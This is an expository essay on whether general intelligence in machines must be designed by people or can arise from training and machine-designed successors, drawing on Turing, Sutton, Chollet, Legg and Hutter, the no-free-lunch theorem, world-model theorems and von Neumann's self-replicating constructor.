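# Must general intelligence in machines be designed by people, or can training and other machines produce it?

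## The two views and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. For most of the field's history, each machine did one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 100 to 200 million positions a second. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt (2022) recalls in *From So Simple a Beginning* that transferring its skill to any other task proved much harder than winning the match. Since about 2020, companies have released systems that write, program and answer questions on most subjects, so an old dispute about the source of such breadth now has some practical importance.

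On one view, AI systems will remain like Deep Blue, but better. People design each system for a limited task, its learning environment tunes how well it does that task, and any real generality would have to come from human designers. On the opposing view, systems designed by people may come to design their own successors, and people might then no longer determine how limited or general those systems are.

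*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes a position close to the first view. It calls the human share in AI problem solving "anthropogenic debt" and holds that much of it concerns kinds of problem that adjusting parameters (the numbers that training changes) cannot deal with. An early and distant precursor of this view is Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. The opposing view goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to educate a machine instead of programming it in full, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine could design better ones.

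### Narrow, general, and how systems learn

A narrow AI is competent only in the task or family of tasks its makers built or trained it for. Deep Blue, the chess computer, is an example. General intelligence is the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including tasks the makers did not foresee. A schoolchild has this ability, since the same child can learn long division, then the violin, then a card game that somebody invented last week. Because the definition requires the ability to learn, a machine with ten thousand skills and no way of gaining another would have little general intelligence, despite its breadth.

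Generality is a matter of degree and hard to measure. Shadbolt, who thought in 2022 that general AI was possible in principle but unlikely any time soon, points out that a single scale is misleading because someone may excel in one sphere and have little or no capacity in another. Researchers who write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also mean different things by "general". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists eight senses, including the ability to perform many predefined tasks, success on tasks or data that were absent from training, variety of goals, and performance that surprises people. Success on tasks absent from training matters most for this dispute, because a maker can always add to a list of predefined tasks by hand, and a long list built that way would be what the first view predicts.

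Generalisation is success on cases or tasks that differ from those in training, and it too comes in degrees. A program trained on photographs of cats generalises a little if it recognises a cat it has never seen, more if it recognises one in a pencil drawing, and much more if its training on photographs helps it to read maps. Even a small generalisation can fail. Shadbolt gives the example of a face-recognition system trained on one population and then used on a very different one.

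Two ways of training come up often, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining means training a model (the program whose parameters the training adjusts) to predict a very large body of text or other data before any task-specific training. Shadbolt's example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on forty-five terabytes of data. He notes that people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, in which actions that score well become more likely. The AI company DeepMind used it to train a program that mastered a range of arcade games.

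### Five inputs

Every learning system needs a task, an environment, a starting structure, a learning rule and a test of success. The environment is whatever supplies the system with data or feedback, such as a game, a simulator, a body of text, a crowd of users or a program that checks answers.

A program can learn noughts and crosses by playing itself. It keeps a table of every board position, with a number for each free square, say 4 to start with. It picks each move at random, and a square's chance of being picked is proportional to its number. On the empty board all nine squares start at 4, so the centre has a chance of 4 in 36, or 11 per cent. After each game, the program adds 3 to the number for each of the winner's moves and subtracts 1 from the number for each of the loser's. If the winner of the first game opened in the centre, the centre's chance rises to 7 in 39, or 18 per cent.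 Over many games the table comes to favour good moves.

The idea predates cheap computers. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) describes a trial-and-error device for the same game. He first built it from matchboxes and coloured beads, and later simulated it on a Pegasus 2 computer. According to Chalkdust's *Menace*, a popular account, the device used 304 matchboxes.

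| Input | In the self-playing program | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play noughts and crosses | The programmer |
| Environment | The board, the rules and an opponent | The programmer writes the rules; the program is its own opponent |
| Starting structure | A table of positions, with equal numbers for all free squares | The programmer |
| Learning rule | Add 3 after a win, take 1 after a loss | The programmer |
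| Test of success | Three in a row | The rules of the game |

People supply nearly everything in the table except the strategy, so a programmer who plays badly could write this program and then lose to it. But the program will never learn draughts, because it has no entry for a draughts board and no amount of play will add one. The starting structure limits what this program can learn. A looser structure in a richer environment might or might not impose a similar limit, and the toy example does not show which.

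GPT-3's task in pretraining, by contrast, is to predict the next word. Its environment is text, written mostly by people who weren't thinking about training a machine. Engineers chose the network and the learning rule, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the word that comes next. People can get the finished model to translate a letter, although nothing in this setup specifies translation. Engineers now also surround such a model with a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task, and some of the competence a user sees may come from the harness.

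### Three claims

The two views combine claims that can be true or false independently. The limits claim is that a system tuned by an environment becomes skilled only at tasks its structure already fits it for. The origin claim is that generality in a machine has to come from human design. The successor claim is that designed systems may come to design systems more capable or more general than themselves. Recursive self-improvement is the repeated version of this, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

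The origin claim does not follow from the limits claim alone. If environments only tune, then generality must already be in the structure, but concluding that somebody put it there requires the further premise that only a person can supply structure.

Suppose a program does nothing but design learning systems. It writes out designs, tests each one, keeps the best and varies them. It cannot play chess or hold a conversation. If one of its designs turned out to be general, the limits claim might still hold, because the program itself would have gained no skill except at searching. But the origin claim would be hard to defend, because no person designed the general system.

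A defender of the origin claim can correctly answer that a person wrote the search program and picked the tests. But if that is enough to credit people with the result, they also get credit for everything any machine ever produces, because people built the first computers. The origin claim could then never be false. For it to be a claim that could be false, it has to mean that people must themselves specify what makes a system general. How much of that a person specifies by choosing good tests is open to debate and may differ from case to case.

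Training alone might produce a general machine, contradicting both the limits claim and the origin claim, and the successor claim could still be false, because a general system might be unable to improve on itself. Human beings are general, and none of them has yet designed a better human brain. A machine that equalled its makers in every field might still lack the insight, computing power or years of experiment needed to design a better machine. The successor claim could also be true in a modest form that doesn't involve generality. A narrow program that lays out faster chips for its own next version produces a successor that is more capable but no less narrow.

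### Turing's child machine

Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". To speed this up, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If so, people would have to write only a small part of the program.

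Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this procedure with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought the experimenter would be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of the kind of mutation that will fix it, whereas evolution relies on chance mutations.

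Turing's account of teaching is recognisably reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. Turing saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language as well. Text plays a comparable role for today's language models, which learn a great deal by predicting it before they receive any reward.

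In Turing's scheme, the designer provides the starting structure and the learning rule, the teacher provides most of the machine's environment, and the experimenter judges whether it succeeds. None of them writes the finished mechanism, and Turing expected teachers to know little about what went on inside the machines they taught. He admitted that his evidence was slight. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success.

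He also left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference from the start. His experimenter is a person, but the comparison with evolution does not require that. Software that could judge child machines and choose the next change could do the same job, and the successor claim concerns this possibility.

### The quarrel over built-in structure

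Priors are what a system has built into it before it learns anything, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how many to supply. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject.

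Sutton's evidence comes from four fields in which general methods beat programs built on human expertise. In chess, massive search beat Kasparov, while other researchers had been putting their understanding of the game into programs. Search succeeded in Go some twenty years later, with the help of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical entries beat those that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors of edges and other features. In each case, Sutton argues, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale. He concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods", meaning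 ways of finding things out, and let the machine make the discoveries.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for getting intelligent behaviour out of simple interactions with the world, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He began with image labelling, one of the most celebrated successes of deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. The networks that label images are convolutional, which means that people designed their front end to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this too would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

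When designers left something out, the networks made mistakes as a result. One meant for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. People could collect and label more pictures until the network gets such signs right, but Brooks considered that another way of building knowledge in, as was choosing the network's architecture and training regime. He called it "sleight of hand" to move the human work elsewhere and then not count it. He also wanted to count money and electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

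Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. He objects to built-in content, such as opening theory or phonemes, whereas Brooks counts human labour of every sort. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post said both were right.

Neither essay provides enough evidence to settle the origin claim. Most of the successes Sutton describes were narrow systems. Massive search produced a chess machine, and statistics produced a speech recogniser, so his history shows general methods winning within a task but not whether they can produce a general system. Brooks shows that people had put a great deal into every success up to 2019, and anyone who says a system learned "by itself" has to account for the contributions he lists. But he claims only that this has been true "so far", and most of the ingenuity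 he describes went into fitting a system to one job. This better supports the idea that people make narrow systems than the idea that only people could make a general one. The human contribution still lacks a proper inventory, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* names an analysis of the "anthropogenic debt" as the most immediately valuable work to do.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project whose expert panels report every five years, addressed this debate in 2021. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* compares it to the nature-nurture debate in psychology and describes a pendulum that swung from general-purpose problem solvers in the 1960s and 1970s to hand-coded expert systems in the 1980s and then to deep learning in the 2010s. The panel took a middle position and called both extremes straw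 men. It observed that even when learning was most in favour, systems did better with an architecture suited to the task, such as transformers (the network design behind GPT-3) for language and convolutional networks for vision. The panel was encouraged by Dr. Fill, a program that combined deep learning, older AI techniques and specific knowledge of crosswords, and that beat every other entrant at the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament.

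The panel also suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending. It cited the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of processing power), growth in model size that it considered unsustainable, shortages of data, and brittleness, such as when changing one pixel could make a system classify a bus as a banana. Deep learning has continued to advance since then. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the next panel's findings, the first of which is that scaling, the use of ever more computation and data, drove the main advances in generative AI over the five years since. The International AI Safety Report (2026) records that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, though they still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

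The worry about limits had some basis. The 2026 panel finds that scaling is now running into constraints on data and computing power, and that effort is shifting towards systems that do more computation while they work on a problem. The middle position did not depend on the forecast, because a network that succeeds through scale can still have an architecture designed by people.

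## Formal arguments about whether an environment can produce generality

Sutton and Brooks argued from the history of AI. Unlike history, a theorem can show that something is impossible, within its assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem comes closest to the limits claim. The mathematician David Wolpert proved it for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a companion result for search and optimisation in 1997.

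### No free lunch

Take a learner that receives two bits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. There are four possible inputs, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Suppose the learner has seen the answers for three inputs.

| Input | Answer seen | The rule "or" | The rule "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
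| 11 | none yet | 1 | 0 |

The three answers the learner has seen eliminate 14 of the 16 rules. Two remain, one that gives 0 for the input 11 and one that gives 1. This happens whatever the three answers are. So if all 16 rules are equally likely, a learner will be right about the input 11 half the time, whether it predicts 0, predicts 1, tosses a coin or analyses the three answers carefully.

Wolpert proved more generally that if every possible rule has equal weight, all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. Similarly, the 1997 result shows that any two search methods that never try the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

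This gives the limits claim some support. A learner can beat chance on new cases only if it starts with a preference among the rules that fit its data and that preference suits the world it is in. The data cannot supply the preference, because those rules all agree with the data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about machine learning in general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that an algorithm outperforms others by being a good fit for its problem.

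But the proof does not depend on whether the preference came from a person, evolution, or a program that had tried out thousands of learners. The theorem also applies to people. If all 16 rules are equally likely, a human expert who sees three rows of the table will average 50 per cent on the fourth. So the theorem cannot show that human designers have something machines must lack.

The usual reply to the theorem is that it averages over all possible worlds, but a learner faces only one. If all 16 rules are equally likely, three answers give no information about the fourth. But if "or" turned up three times as often as "exclusive or", a learner that predicted 1 after the three answers they share would be right 75 per cent of the time.

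The actual world has regularities that recur across subjects. Things that are close together tend to be alike, causes come before effects, and short descriptions are often accurate. A learner that starts with a preference for such patterns might do well at physics, cooking and card games even if its makers never thought of any of them. The theorem does not settle how much a learner can achieve with such a broad preference.

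Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an approach that spends finite energy on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, since each task's share would then approach zero. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this varies. Training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share some structure, but it can do harm, known as negative transfer, when they compete for the same capacity in a network. The argument rules out a machine that does everything well, but not one that does a wide range of things well.

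### A score over all environments

If the trouble with the no-free-lunch average is that all worlds count equally, a different weighting might give general intelligence an exact meaning. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their informal definition, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts. The formal version is a sum:

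Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks each action based on everything observed so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is capped, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, which measures how complicated μ is. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

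The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the more complicated environment and 0.2 in the simpler one has a total of 0.056. An agent that scores 0.6 in both has a total of 0.094.

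Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so to score well in many of them it has to find out. The measure therefore tests learning as well as performance. Goldfeder and colleagues overlook this when they object that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. Their other objection, that no machine with finite resources could perform well in every computable environment, is stronger.

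Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI contains no knowledge of chess, language or any other subject. In principle, then, a single starting structure with a very broad preference for shorter programs can do as well on this average as any other, even if no designer foresees the tasks.

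But nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation and no program can work out K for every environment. An engineer who approximates it has to choose which possibilities the machine will ignore, and each choice makes the machine better suited to some environments than others. K also depends on the programming language in which the program's length is measured. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and would count for a lot. The formula defines generality without referring to human beings, but it doesn't show how general a real machine could become or what sort of training would make it so.

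It also fits some systems awkwardly. Ng (2025) points out in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that image and video generators often have no clearly defined environment, goal or reward.

### Skill paid for with data or with the developer's knowledge

An agent with hand-written strategies for a thousand simple environments could get a respectable score from Legg and Hutter's formula. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher then at Google, thought that any measure of skill alone was open to this problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalisation. Experience is the data or practice it receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far the cases in the test differ from anything the system could have prepared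 for. Without its weighting terms, his formula is an average, over the tasks in scope, of

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well. One learned it from 50 games, another learned it from 5 million, and the third learned nothing because an expert player wrote its strategy. All three would score the same on a test of skill. On Chollet's measure of intelligence, the program that needed 50 games would score much higher, provided it did not start with more built-in knowledge than the others.

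Enough data can make a system skilled because it will have already met nearly every case that comes up. The self-playing program for noughts and crosses has an entry for every position, so after enough games no position is new to it. A developer's knowledge can also make a system skilled. Much of what looked like Deep Blue's understanding of chess was its programmers' understanding. Chollet therefore wanted to test systems on tasks that are new to both the machine and its developer, since otherwise the developer may have solved the problem in advance. He designed the first of the ARC-AGI tests, a set of puzzles, on this principle.

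This version of the limits claim is the hardest to refute with a demonstration. However many exams a language model passes, a defender can ask how much text it was trained on and how much its engineers had prepared it for that kind of question. That is a fair question, because such models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

However, Chollet defined a quantity and did not prove that training cannot increase it. A program that has practised a thousand card games might learn the next one in a few rounds, in which case the environment would have improved the learner itself. A sceptic would answer that the thousand games belong in the denominator, as experience or as priors. It is difficult to decide how to account for earlier training, because people have had some too. When we admire an adult for learning bridge in an evening, we don't subtract twenty years of playing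 other games or the evolution of the human brain. Chollet proposed comparing machines with people and allowing both the same basic priors.

Ng prefers to separate the quality of a system's output from how efficiently the system learned to produce it, so a slow learner can still count as highly intelligent. This is reasonable if the aim is to do a known task. It is less useful for a task nobody foresaw, because a system that needs five million examples can't learn a task for which only fifty exist.

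Chollet's definition gives even less support to the claim about origin, because it treats a prior the same way whether a person wrote it, evolution produced it or another program found it.

### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is Enough* (2021) makes nearly the opposite case. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, wrote it with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who had published *The Bitter Lesson* two years earlier. They proposed that the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as perception, memory, language, social skill and generalisation, can all arise from the single aim of maximising reward in a rich environment.

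One example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward depends on how well fed it is. To eat through the winter, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its stores, and allow for other squirrels that might steal them. No one has to specify these abilities separately, because a sufficiently good learner in that environment will acquire them to increase its reward. On this account, general intelligence is what a learner needs to get reward in an environment as varied as the natural world.

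If that is right, a person can set a very simple test of success and a learner can develop a broad set of abilities, most of which nobody designed. The limits claim would then hold only for narrow environments or for learners whose structure is too rigid. The noughts-and-crosses program has both a narrow environment and a structure that is too rigid.

The argument is weakest in its step from what an environment rewards to what a learner finds. Flight would help a squirrel that lives among cats, but a squirrel does not grow wings just because they would be useful. Silver and his colleagues did not guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and they accepted that how quickly abilities emerge depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and what the designer builds in. A critic can therefore grant that reward is enough in principle and still hold that people have to supply most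 of the structure for any learner with realistic resources. Silver and his colleagues presented the hypothesis as a conjecture, and a failed experiment would not refute it, because its defenders could always blame the learner or the environment.

### What competent agents must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This holds whatever the agent's architecture and however it was trained.

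The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, such as the positions on a board. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the state and action determine the probability, P, of each possible next state. These probabilities never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A world model is a set of estimates of P, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

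A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, or at least 90 per cent of it when δ is 0.1.

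The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose that pressing a lever lights a lamp with a probability of 0.3. The agent must press the lever ten times, and its first move commits it to the goal of either lighting the lamp at most k times or lighting it more than k times. When k is 2, "more than two" is the better bet, with a 62 per cent chance, and when k is 3, "at most three" is better, with a 65 per cent chance. An agent that always takes the better bet therefore switches goals between 2 and 3, from which an observer can infer that the lamp lights about three times in ten. The agent could not switch at the right point, for this and for other lamps, without some information about how often they light.

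For agents that are competent without being perfect, the estimate has a limited error:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success has an error bound of 0.20 if it has that chance on goals of up to 101 steps. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that needs to succeed only at the next step can do its job perfectly and reveal nothing about P.

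The strongest point against the limits claim is that the proof requires competence at only a small set of n suitable goals. The model recovered from that competence would in principle be enough to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment. So training on a few tasks can force an agent to acquire information that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained on.

Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random moves, then recovered a model of the environment from each agent's choices. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. The models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the formula suggests. However, 20 states is very few compared with the thousands in noughts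 and crosses.

The theorem shows what a competent agent must contain, but not that any course of training will produce one. *Reward is Enough* did not show this either. Richens and colleagues note that their result establishes only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also conclude that training an agent to be general in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world, which is complicated, unpredictable and only partly observable.

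The theorem also concerns generality within a single environment. An agent that could bring about any possible sequence of positions in noughts and crosses would meet its conditions without knowing anything about draughts. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one, because it also requires knowledge of causes.

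*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and it need not see which state it is in. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, provided the environment can be restarted.

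Cifuentes calls his result somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even when all states look identical to the agent. He explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. After its first choice, the agent may be unable to do better than moving at random. It only has to judge correctly which of two bets is more likely to succeed. He adds that the result might fail if agents were penalized for taking too long. These theorems establish that an observer can recover a table of probabilities from the agent's choices, so the term "world model" somewhat overstates the result.

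### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, rejects the concept of general intelligence that all these arguments share. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general. For example, he said people play chess badly because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

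The 2026 paper develops the argument with an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is good only by human standards, and writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. The paper argues that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. They adapt very well within that range but cannot perceive their blind spots outside it.

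Part of the case is a counting argument from Goldfeder and colleagues, who say there are so many possible functions that a human brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them. Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 functions with a yes-or-no output, but thirty inputs allow 2 to the power of 2^30. Specifying one of those takes about 1.07 billion bits, slightly more than the billion that Turing thought would be enough for a machine to pass for a person in conversation.

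The arithmetic is sound, but nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody has any reason to learn. Counting every rule equally repeats the averaging in the no-free-lunch theorem and has the same drawback. The argument shows that no finite mind is universal, but not how broad a mind can be across problems that have some structure.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reports, he conceded the practical point of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad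 data) to be approximate Turing machines, which could in principle carry out any computation. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence seems to mean adapting to any computable task, given time and resources. They say people are capable of neither. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite.

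Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of his reply. A laptop with enough memory and the right program can carry out any computation, but it isn't generally intelligent, because someone has to supply the program. Likewise, an architecture won't necessarily learn everything it could compute. His remark about inventing chess is more telling. Evolution cannot have selected people for designing aircraft, yet some people do it, so abilities that served one set of tasks also serve very different ones. LeCun and his co-authors would call this a remarkable power of adaptation. They agree that people can learn a wide range of things quickly, but they object to the word "general".

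Much of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of words. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI research aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to outdo people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, and they say their definition is closest to Chollet's. If general intelligence is a capacity to learn widely, such a system would have more of it than any human. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are quarrelling over semantics, and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a field is choosing its goal, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to define the goal as imitating people.

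Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems outperform general ones. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, made large gains because everything about it served that one task. A system that also has to fold laundry will probably be worse at predicting protein structures, unless it develops specialised parts. This is a good reason to expect that specialists will often outperform broad systems, but it doesn't show that broad systems are impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept Sutton's bitter lesson, and they distinguish a system's specialisation in a subject from its engineers' knowledge of that subject. As computing power grows, they expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts their structure.

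LeCun said in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering that human-level intelligence in machines is possible, and he does not think that machines will remain behind people. Hassabis defends generality without assuming that machines have already achieved it. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that he considered the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

If LeCun is right, the limits claim applies to every possible learner, including people, so it is no reason to expect less of machines than of people. A limited learner might still be able to do everything people can do and much more, and LeCun and his co-authors want to build that kind of machine.

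If nothing is general, it makes no sense to ask whether generality has to come from human design. One could restate the origin claim in terms of breadth of adaptation, but in LeCun's account humans adapt most broadly, and he credits evolution with their abilities.

The successor claim still holds, because a machine could design a more capable machine whether or not either counted as general. Goldfeder and colleagues even expect systems to surpass people without imitating them, through self-play, evolutionary search and large-scale exploration in simulation. These methods can improve a system at a task without needing a person who knows how to do it better, but they still need a way to tell better attempts from worse ones.

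## Formal arguments about whether a machine can design a better machine

One objection to the claim that a machine can design a better machine dates from 1843. That year the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She added in her *Notes by the Translator* that the engine could originate nothing and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of all machines, a machine can design a better one only when people already know how to design it.

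Turing agreed that Lovelace had seen no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but he thought this was mostly because her evidence was limited. With enough storage and speed, the Engine could have imitated any other digital machine, so if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have too.

Turing also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to a mistake philosophers and mathematicians are prone to, which is to assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, so there is no value in working them out. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict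 the next one.

A programmer can specify a procedure without knowing what it will produce, as when a noughts-and-crosses program beats its author. The same could apply to a procedure for designing machines. Turing expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure.

In 1962, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* called it a cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Good thought the cliché was becoming less convincing because programs had found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

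### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann considered a related puzzle. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and some of their descendants have become more complicated. Yet a machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it, plus the apparatus to read the plan and assemble the parts. Each generation of machines would then be simpler than the last.

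Von Neumann's solution, described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, was a machine with four parts: a constructor that can build any machine from a description of it, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that runs the other two, and a description of the constructor, copier and controller. The controller has the constructor build a new set of working parts from the description, has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the machine copies the description without interpreting it, the description need not contain a description of itself. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy.

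Suppose the description has 1,000 instructions and a copying error adds 50 that happen to specify a drill. The parent has no drill, but its grandchildren will have one. They will be more complicated than the parent and will pass the drill on to their own offspring. If the error damages the instructions for the constructor instead, the line will probably die out.

Von Neumann conjectured that machines below some threshold of complexity can produce only simpler machines, while those above it can produce machines at least as complicated as themselves. He gave no figure for the threshold. His lectures, collected in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, cover evolution as well as copying. He considered copying alone trivial because crystals do it. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the idea mathematically and proved that reproduction degenerates in most cases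 but that a threshold exists.

Von Neumann's constructor is a counterexample to the claim that a machine's offspring must be simpler than their parent. But a more complicated machine is not necessarily better, and the constructor builds only what its description specifies. Von Neumann left improving the descriptions to mutation and selection.

### The limit on information

The idea that a machine cannot produce more than it contains also has a mathematical version. It uses the K of Legg and Hutter's formula, also called algorithmic complexity, which for a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p takes no input and prints the design of a successor s, then

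K(s) ≤ length of p + c

This follows because p is itself a program that prints s. The constant c allows for differences between programming languages and does not depend on p or s. If p prints a list of designs, picking out one of them takes extra bits, about ten for the thousandth.

The inequality is correct, so a program that receives no outside input cannot design a successor with much more algorithmic complexity than its own. But a machine can be more skilful without being more complex. A program of a few pages could play Go perfectly by following every possible game to its end and choosing the best move, although it would take far too long to run in practice. A program that stored a million bad moves picked at random would have a much higher K, but it would lose to the shorter program.

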